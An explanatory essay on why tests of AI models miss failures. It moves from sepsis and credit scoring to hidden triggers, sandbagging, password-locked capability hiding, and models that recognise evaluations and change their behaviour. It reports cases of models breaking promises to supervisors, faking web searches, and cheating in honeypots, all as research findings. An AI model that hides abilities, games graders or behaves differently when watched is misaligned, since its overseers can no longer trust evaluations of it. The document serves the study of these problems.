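Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers outside the company then tested the model on other patients and published their results from 2021 onwards. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it in several of these studies.

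The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

Wong and colleagues list likely causes of the gap besides the new populations. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe those because they already suspect an infection. The studies had also compared the model's scores with different definitions of sepsis, which may account for part of the gap.

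Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

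Epic's average was about right this time, but a hospital would have needed more information to use the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Of the patients who scored above these thresholds, 13% at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation, which amounts to drawing a new test set from the population it will treat.

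The new study also has gaps. It counted a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom both the doctors and the model missed does not appear as a failure. At Michigan it also left out 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the figure of 0.82 does not cover those patients. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores, so there were far fewer independent cases than scores. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.72 when judged score by score over the whole stay instead of patient by patient.

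### When the model may have trained on the test

A test set also has to be fresh, meaning that it wasn't used to choose or train the model. A lender that used its 3,000 cases to choose among forty models can still correct the bound by allowing for forty chances of a lucky result, which raises it from $3/n$ to about $6.7/n$, or 0.22%. No such correction is available if the developer may have trained the model on the test cases, which is hard to rule out for a language model trained on much of the internet.

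*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who has a sample of cases with their correct answers and sees the model's outputs on them, but knows nothing about its training. The developer may have had the same sample. Suppose one model is right about every case, while another has memorised the sample and is wrong about everything else. Their outputs on the sample are identical, so the evaluator must give both the same estimated error rate. Their true error rates differ by the share of the population outside the sample, so the estimate must be wrong by at least half that share for one of them.

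This does no harm if the sample covers nearly everything people will ask. Talwar calls a distribution $D$ amenable if, for each number $t$, some set $U_t$ of at most $t$ inputs covers all but a share $a_t$ of it,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x \notin U_t] \le a_t,$$

and this leftover share can be made as small as we like by allowing more inputs. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation from possibly used test cases is possible for amenable distributions and, trivial cases aside, for no others. Even then it is expensive. If $k$ inputs make up the whole population, the evaluator may need on the order of $k$ times as many cases as a fresh test would take.

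Memorised answers can be useful in a transit agency's chatbot. Many passengers will ask what a monthly pass costs, and a model that has memorised the right answer can give it to them. Removing that question from the test because it appears in the training data would make the test worse. Memorisation helps far less with loan applications. Each contains 2,400 numbers, so hardly any two are alike, and 3,000 memorised cases cover almost none of next year's applications.

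The obvious remedy is to collect fresh cases with known outcomes, which brings back the ordinary bounds. Talwar also asks what an evaluator can do with fresh inputs whose correct answers nobody has supplied. Extra queries of this kind help if the evaluator knows what sort of rule the right answers follow. Suppose each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the right answer $c(x)$ is 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has told the evaluator which positions count. Write $\oplus$ for addition in which $1+1=0$, applied place by place. Then for any string $r$,

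$$c(x) = c(x \oplus r) \oplus c(r).$$

The evaluator can therefore reconstruct an answer for test case $x$ without asking the model about $x$. It picks a random $r$, asks about $x \oplus r$ and $r$, combines the two answers, and takes a majority vote over several choices of $r$. Memorising $x$ does not help the model, because the questions are about other strings. The evaluator compares the reconstructed answers with the known ones, then checks on fresh inputs how often the model's direct answers differ from its reconstructed ones. Together, the two comparisons give an estimate of the model's error rate.

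The method needs some cases with known answers and a rule of a known kind. Nobody knows such a rule for who repays a loan. Talwar's negative result assumes the worst about the developer. If an honest developer's training data happened to include some test questions, the model may well have learned much more than those questions, but the test score can't establish that it did.

### Why a rate says little about one applicant

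Even if every assumption holds, the 0.1% bound is for the error rate across all applications. A rejected applicant wants to know how often rejections are wrong. If the model rejected 400 of the 3,000 applications, the clean test is consistent with up to $3/400$, or about 0.75%, of rejections being wrongful. This bound is more than seven times higher, with the same model and data, because it is based on a smaller group.

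Suppose the applicant is also self-employed, and only 30 of the 3,000 test cases involved self-employed people. Thirty cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% in this group. A low overall rate doesn't rule this out. If self-employed people make up 1% of applicants and receive all the wrongful rejections, an overall rate of 0.1% means the model wrongly rejects one in ten of them.

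The applicant belongs to many groups (people under 30, people in Seville, people who apply at midnight), and the model may have a different failure rate in each. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which rate applies to a single case the reference class problem. The narrowest group contains only the applicant, so none of the 2,400 test inputs come from it. Wider groups have more data but resemble the applicant less. Statistics can show how uncertain each rate is, but to choose between them the lender needs some idea of which facts about a person affect the model's errors, and it doesn't have that for its network.

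Wong and colleagues think the newer sepsis model is probably better at spotting infections patients arrive with than infections they catch in hospital, though the study did not measure the two groups separately. A doctor treating someone who has been on a ward for a week should therefore hesitate to rely on the hospital's overall figure for the model. The average is more useful to the lender, which makes thousands of decisions and bears their combined cost, than to an applicant, who gets only one decision.

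### Forecasting from near misses

The $3/n$ bound uses only whether each case passed. Testing a language model can provide more information, because the model usually picks its words partly at random, and a prompt that gets a harmless answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts can both pass a test even if one has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and the other has a one-in-fifty chance.

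Their method looks at how these probabilities are distributed among the worst prompts and extends the pattern. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, under fairly general conditions, for large $n$

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b,$$

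which is a straight line. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small test and read off the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 prompts would elicit such instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to succeed, since an attacker who sends enough weak prompts will eventually get an answer.

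A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still much more informative than a pass rate about failures that never occurred in the test. It assumes that the worst prompts in a large set continue the pattern of the worst in a small one. A rare trigger unlike anything in the sample would break that pattern without warning. Jones and colleagues also drew their small and large sets from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered fewer than a million prompts, whereas widely used models receive billions a day.

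The lender could similarly check how close the highest scores among trial borrowers who repaid came to the cut-off. If even the highest was far below it, wrongful rejections are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. If dozens were just below it, the model passed the test partly by luck.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has instead tried to make test prompts resemble those a model will meet after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, delete the earlier model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders measure how often the new model misbehaves, and the researchers use that rate to forecast its behaviour after release. They later check the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic. Because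 the prompts come from ordinary use, the new model is also less likely to recognise them as a test.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories those tests cover, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half in 13 cases across several releases. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in seven.

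Replay did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. Where the rate had changed by at least half, it was closer in eight of 11 categories. So replay seems most useful for spotting large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

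The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Users' behavior had changed little in the relevant respects. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, the rates were still wrong, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Such a mismatch is easy to overlook because the prompts can be representative even when the system answering them differs slightly from the one customers use.

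Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise because OpenAI and other developers generally cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. With recent private data, they were off by a factor of 1.75.

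A replay will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate to account for this. That requires knowing roughly which conversations those are, and a new model may fail in conversations where the old one did not.

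## How models with the same test results can differ on unseen cases

Suppose the lender is choosing between two credit models, A and B, and runs both on the same 3,000 trial applications. A and B give each applicant the same score, and neither wrongly rejects anyone. The models differ only on newcomers, meaning here people who moved to the country in the past month and already have a mortgage there. Model A scores newcomers like anyone else, while model B scores them all above the cut-off for rejection. If one applicant in 100,000 is a newcomer, there is a 97% chance that the 3,000 applications include none, in which case the results don't distinguish A from B.

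The $3/n$ bound holds for both models. Each wrongly rejects at most one applicant in 100,000 in the trial population, far below 0.1%. But one model will approve a loan for a newcomer who applies next week and the other will reject it, and the lender can't tell from the test which model will approve it.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. A test records a model's outputs on finitely many inputs.
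2. Unless the test covers every possible input, many functions match the whole record and give different outputs elsewhere.
3. The record fits all of these functions equally well.
4. Therefore, any reason to expect one output over another on an untested input must come partly from something else, such as how the testers drew the cases, how the developer made the model, or what is inside it.

The lookup table from earlier shows how many functions premise 2 involves. A lender that asks 20 yes-or-no questions has a table of 1,048,576 rows. A test of 3,000 different rows leaves 1,045,576 untested, so $2^{1{,}045{,}576}$ possible tables would produce the same test record. For any applicant in an untested row, half of those tables give "accept" and half give "reject".

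Random sampling is one of the further grounds in the conclusion, and the $3/n$ bound depends on it. But the bound limits only a rate, so it doesn't determine the verdict on any particular untested row.

### Green and grue

The argument applies to any prediction from past cases, and philosophers discussed it long before anyone tested neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents that American philosopher's version, which uses emeralds. Suppose every emerald that people have examined before a certain time $t$ is green. This seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman then defines a new word. If $E_x$ means that someone examines $x$ before $t$,

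$$x \text{ is grue} \iff (E_x \text{ and } x \text{ is green}) \text{ or } (\text{not } E_x \text{ and } x \text{ is blue}).$$

Every emerald in the record is grue as well as green. The record therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be blue.

Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words you start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions one. Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before $t$ and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them our word would be the one that mentions a time. No rule of grammar or logic favours our vocabulary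 over theirs. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

Whether model B's grue-like rule is more complex than A's depends on the vocabulary used to state them. In ordinary terms, B's rule needs an exception for newcomers. But a network computes its own intermediate quantities from the 2,400 inputs. If one of them is high both for people with bad debts and for newcomers, B's whole rule is "reject when this quantity is high", and A's rule needs the exception. Entrenchment doesn't apply to these quantities, because it comes from people's past use of words.

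In practice, nobody worries about emeralds turning blue, because we know something about how emeralds are made and have no reason to think their colour depends on when we look. We have less such knowledge of trained models, and a programmer can make software change its behaviour on a given date with one line of code.

### Fifty image classifiers that differ only in their seed

Models A and B are invented, but ordinary training also produces models that score the same on a test and differ on other cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues documented this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training population.

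One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each sick person infects per day and $D$ is the number of days the illness lasts. If the observed rate is 0.2, $\beta = 0.7$ with a two-day illness fits the data about as well as $\beta = 0.3$ with a ten-day illness. The first pair predicts that about 4.5% of the population will be sick at the peak, and the second predicts 30%. Fitting the early data more carefully will hardly help to choose between them, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can tell which pair is right.

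The researchers trained the same type of network several times on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that determines things like the network's starting parameters. Fifty image classifiers trained this way averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which are designed to probe how models handle a particular change. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the models also did badly, but their accuracy hardly differed.

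The researchers found the same pattern in other fields. Classifiers for diabetic eye disease scored alike on images from familiar cameras, but their results varied much more on a type of camera missing from the training data. Language models trained from different random seeds relied to different degrees on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Genetic risk scores performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied more on people from elsewhere.

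The change of population explains why average accuracy fell on the pixelated images, but not why the fifty models performed differently from one another, since they all saw the same images. A developer who picks one of the fifty by its ImageNet score is choosing its behaviour on pixelated images more or less at random.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models and found that accuracy on a changed population was usually strongly correlated with accuracy on the original one. The correlation was much weaker in some cases, including tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data. D'Amour and colleagues had also noticed that robustness and ordinary accuracy tend to improve together as models and their training sets grow. Ordinary test scores are therefore useful for comparing how a weak model and a much stronger one will handle unfamiliar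 inputs, but they can't help someone choose among fifty models with the same score.

### A rare trigger in 10,000 random cases

D'Amour and colleagues measured how far apart some real models were. A theorem in Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, instead calculates how wrong a tester could be in the worst case. The tester in this theorem is passive, which means that they draw $m$ cases at random from the test distribution and see only the outputs. From these they try to estimate the model's average loss in deployment. A safe and an unsafe model behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. A random test case is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a random deployment case with probability at least $\delta$. The loss gap $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. Whatever method the tester uses,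 for at least one of the two models

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

In the lender's case, the triggers are newcomers, so $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. Suppose a bank that arranges mortgages for people moving from abroad begins to refer its customers to the lender, and newcomers come to make up half of all applicants, so $\delta = 0.5$. Suppose also that every newcomer would repay. Model B wrongly rejects all of them, model A rejects none of them, and neither model wrongly rejects anyone else, so $L = 1$. To be more careful than before, the lender tests 10,000 random applications from the trial months.

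The chance that none of them comes from a newcomer is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. In that event A and B produce identical records, and the lender has to give both the same estimate. But the true rate of wrongful rejection among the new applicants is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. An estimate of 0 is right for A and wrong by 0.5 for B, and an estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 for both. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

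$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{4} \times 0.905 \approx 0.11.$$

So for one of the models, the lender must expect to be off by at least 11 percentage points. The real figure is higher, because Srivastava's proof counts only whether an estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. When no newcomer appears, which has a probability of 0.905, the lender's errors for A and B average at least 0.25. The expected error for one of them is therefore at least $0.25 \times 0.905$, or about 23 percentage points.

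To have a 95% chance of including a newcomer, the lender would need about 300,000 random applications. It would do better to notice that its customers have changed. If newcomers remained one applicant in 100,000, the difference between A and B would hardly affect the overall error rate. The large error arises only when a group is rare in testing and common in use, as when a manufacturer tests a self-driving car on very few snowy roads and then sells it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. (A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them fits the same description, with ordinary use as the trigger.)

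### Testers who choose their own queries

The 11-point bound does not apply when the tester can choose the inputs. Someone at the lender who thinks of newcomers can make up one application from a newcomer, run both models on it, and see the difference. The manufacturer can also test its car in snow.

To get a bound for such testers, Srivastava has to hide the triggers better. The theorem scatters them across all possible inputs at random, so that every input, however carefully the tester chooses it, has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger. With 10,000 queries and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the tester has at most a 10% chance of hitting one. The resulting bound is

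$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which is about 0.000002 in this example, or 50,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

The bound is small because the unsafe model is barely more dangerous than the safe one. Its triggers are scattered at random, so users, like the tester, will hit one only about once in 100,000 tries on average. In the formula, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$.

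The gap becomes large again if whoever supplies the inputs in deployment knows something about the triggers that the tester doesn't. The loan broker, for example, already knows of a flaw in the credit model, while the tester has to search for it among an enormous number of possible applications. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can even hide a trigger so well that no tester with realistic computing power would find it through queries alone.

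When the population changes in ordinary ways, no one is hiding anything from testers, and they can protect themselves by asking who will use the model and testing it on such people. They still have to think of the right groups, and most people would not think of newcomers with mortgages.

### Showing that a model can or cannot do something

People who test powerful language models often want to rule out an ability, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software. A model has the ability if at least one combination of prompt and tools lets it succeed, so one success proves it. Ruling the ability out would require knowing that every combination fails, and testers can try only a few.

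Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had warned that models sometimes have abilities that researchers haven't noticed. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. When a project called Naptime gave the same model different scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

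The lower bound also may not hold for real break-ins, because they are not drawn from a benchmark's questions and the model might do better or worse at them.

A failed attempt to bring out an ability is more informative when the worry is misuse by people. In that case, only abilities that an attacker could bring out matter, so testers who are reliably better at this than the attackers can learn a good deal from their own failures. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current tests fall well short of that standard. Attackers who obtain the model's weights are in essentially the same position as the testers and have as much time as they like.

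We can still know that a model lacks an ability. The lender's credit model cannot write a poem, because it returns a single number. We know this without testing it, from how the model is built, which is one of the further grounds in the numbered argument. A language model can return any text, so its output format rules out much less.

### When the model can see more than the tester

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that if a model hides what it can do, testers cannot show that it lacks an ability, however hard they try to draw that ability out. The argument is about what testers can notice, and a small example illustrates most of it.

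Suppose a tester sends a model worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The tester looks only at final answers, so they can't tell apart two solutions with the same answer. This groups the 20 solutions into ten pairs, and Mahran calls such a grouping a partition. In Mahran's echo test, the model has to send back a solution, and the tester accepts any reply that has the same final answer as the one they sent.

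A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can always pass by ignoring the reasoning and returning a valid solution with the same final answer. A model that reads only the answer can give the same replies. Passing therefore proves that a model can tell the ten answers apart, but not that it can tell good reasoning from bad.

Now suppose a model misreads every 8 as a 3. If two solutions have the same reasoning but one ends in 8 and the other in 3, the model processes them as the same input and has to give the same reply to both. The tester expects different replies, so the model must fail at least one of them. Tests can therefore expose a distinction that the model doesn't register, but they can't expose one that it registers but ignores in its replies.

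The tester could bring in a colleague who reads the reasoning. A cooperative model would then return flawed solutions when given flawed ones and valid solutions when given valid ones, proving that it can tell the two apart. But a model could hide this ability by always returning valid solutions, and it would then fail in exactly the same cases as a model that reads only answers. Mahran proves more generally that no tester, however perceptive, can use behaviour to distinguish a weaker model from one that imitates it exactly. An argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model is cooperating.

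The theorem concerns only which inputs a model can tell apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. For example, a model can detect flawed reasoning and still be unable to correct it. The theorem also shows only that concealment is possible. To conceal an ability perfectly, a model would need detailed information about how a weaker model answers, including which mistakes it makes.

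It also applies only if the testers leave the model unchanged. Mahran discusses experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Cameron Tice and colleagues told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. To use either method, testers need access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model further.

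### Trained models are not arbitrary functions

Srivastava's theorems describe worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. The numbered argument has a similar limit, because nearly all of the $2^{1{,}045{,}576}$ tables that match the lender's test are patternless lists of verdicts that no one expects training to produce. Training adjusts parameters that affect many inputs at once, so what a network learns from one applicant tends to carry over to similar applicants. An exception like model B's would need some cause, such as an oddity in the data or a person who put it there. Without any sign of such a cause, the lender could reasonably judge A more likely.

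This seems largely right, but it doesn't refute the argument's conclusion that further grounds are needed. How the developer made the model is one of those grounds. The lender's confidence then depends on a claim about what training tends to produce, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Training a model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, is one way to get evidence about how far training determines behavior on unseen cases. If the resulting models agree on unfamiliar inputs, the data and training method have settled the outcome there. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers partly support the view that training constrains this behavior. On pixelated images, their accuracy typically differed by a few percentage points, whereas arbitrary functions would have been right on about one image in a thousand, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories. But the models did differ, even without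 an adversary or a planted trigger, and the difference didn't show up in the ordinary test.

The forecasts that Jones and colleagues made from near misses are also evidence. Most were within a factor of ten, which would be very surprising if the model's behaviour on new prompts were unrelated to its behaviour on old ones. The most direct evidence would come from searching many ordinarily trained models for triggers that nobody planted and measuring how often they occur. Such a search has the same limits as any other black-box test, though Srivastava shows that a sufficiently accurate probe of the model's internals could overcome them.

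Such evidence applies to the kind of training that produced it. Regularities found in image classifiers may not hold for a language model that has gone through several further stages of training. They also don't help if someone had a motive to plant a trigger, because what matters then is what that person wanted the model to do.

The lender can collect some evidence itself fairly cheaply by training fifty versions of its credit model from different seeds and running them all on next year's applications. It doesn't have to wait to learn who repays. If the versions disagree about an applicant, the training data did not determine the verdict, and a loan officer should review the application. If all fifty agree, the training method reliably leads to that verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong, for example in a recession.

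## When a model recognises that it is being tested

The lender's credit model returns the same score for the same 2,400 numbers, whether they come from a test set or from a customer. A language model would likewise give the same probabilities for identical text in a test and in use, but the text is rarely identical. Testers often place an agent in an invented company with invented files, and another language model may write what the agent's tools return. Some models detect signs like these and behave differently.

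*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation and not ordinary use. Sometimes a model writes something like "This appears to be a test" in its chain of thought, and researchers can count such statements. To find unstated awareness, they have to compare the model's behaviour across settings or, with white-box access, probe its activations.

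### Telling, guessing and acting

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old code. In one folder, the agent finds a warning not to delete the files because another team still uses them. A tester planted the warning to see whether the agent would respect it. The agent may recognise the test, guess what the tester is measuring, and keep or delete the files because of that guess.

Models have been able to recognise tests and identify their purpose for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two kinds apart, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. When the prompt said that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified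 the test's purpose 93% of the time. All the models guessed "test" too often.

Neither ability makes a test misleading by itself. If the agent recognises the test but deletes the files exactly as often as it would at a real company, the tester's figure holds for real companies. Let $g$ stand for what the model takes the situation to be (ordinary work, a test of respect for warnings, and so on), and let $r_g$ be its failure rate when it takes the situation that way. If the tasks in the test match those in use,

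$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \big(P_{\text{test}}(g) - P_{\text{use}}(g)\big)\, r_g.$$

The difference is zero if $r_g$ is the same for every $g$, which means the model doesn't act on its guess. It is also zero if every guess is as common in use as in the test.

Otherwise the test can overstate or understate the failure rate. Suppose the agent never suspects a test during real work and deletes the files 30% of the time. In the test, it deletes them 10% of the time if it guesses that the tester is measuring respect for warnings, and 70% of the time if it guesses that the note is a trick it should ignore. If the two guesses are equally common, the test gives a failure rate of 40%, which is higher than the real 30%. If the agent guesses correctly nine times in ten, the test gives 16%, which is too low.

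A model that behaves differently in tests than in use hasn't necessarily recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that shallow formatting cues can shift behaviour on their own, and that a model can represent the difference internally without changing its behaviour.

### Six models that did better in use than in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave well because they notice a test. Their study, which OpenAI published on 3 November, covers agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. They compared each of six models' success rates in a safety evaluation and in real situations that called for a comparable decision. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de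 IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the evaluation measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

All six models succeeded less often in the test cases than in the real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

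The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%. These two objectives can conflict because a genuine warning may appear in the same kinds of files and tool outputs where an attacker would hide instructions, so an agent trying to resist attackers could ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen saw the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

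These figures are only correlations. Some of the planted warnings may have looked suspicious, which would explain both the wrong guesses and the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one had large, opposite effects on the success rate.

That is good evidence that the objective matters, but naming an objective in the prompt also gives the agent a hint about what to do. Telling an agent that the test is about respecting warnings more or less instructs it to respect them. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the model guessing the objective for itself.

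The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Infobae reports that the researchers call their matching of test cases to real ones approximate and say that a sample of six models limits their conclusions. If the warnings in the evaluation were vaguer than those in the Codex records, or more inconvenient to obey, the models would have failed more often in the test even if they hadn't suspected a test. The experiment with different prompts avoids this problem by keeping the test tasks the same, but it can't show how much of the original gap came from wrong guesses.

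### What a guess about the grader can do

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to change a model's assumptions about its graders without putting anything in the prompt. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes the method. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the developer's leadership valued honesty, but the automated graders rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. In the other, the graders rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task, even by lying. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that required editing a certain file, and required it to promise a supervisor that it would not edit that file.

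A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents said graders reward finishing, and in 9% when they said graders reward honesty. It mostly followed the graders' preferences even though the leadership wanted the opposite. The checkpoint is an intermediate version of an older model, so current products may behave quite differently. But the result addresses the worry about hints, because the prompt gave neither copy an objective.

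Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case. In an August 2026 study, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated on benchmarks. But on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on these tests too by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A safety test with an obvious grader would therefore make this model look more dangerous than most of its users would find it.

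The type of test a model suspects can also change how it responds to ordinary harmful requests. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent 55 such requests to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 500 times each. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it treated it as a test of its safety. The researchers then inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that described the request as one type of test or the other. Ten of the eleven sentences they tried shifted its behaviour in the expected direction. They had picked the 55 requests that produced the most awareness of being tested, so the effect on a typical set of requests may be smaller.

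A model that suspects it is in a safety test may not behave more safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often when its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation (24% of episodes) than when it did not (39%). In one episode, however, a model noted in its reasoning that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it concluded that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

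### One added sentence and Claude Fable 5.2

In a small experiment in November 2026, a model cheated less when told it was in a benchmark, which is closer to the result people usually fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test environment that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one sentence to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

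peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the chart covers a single change to the prompt, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. Both versions of the prompt were also tests. The drop from 34% to 7% measures the effect of an announcement, and it doesn't reveal how often Fable 5.2 cheats for a real customer. If the model sometimes recognised the honeypot without the sentence, even the 34% may be too low.

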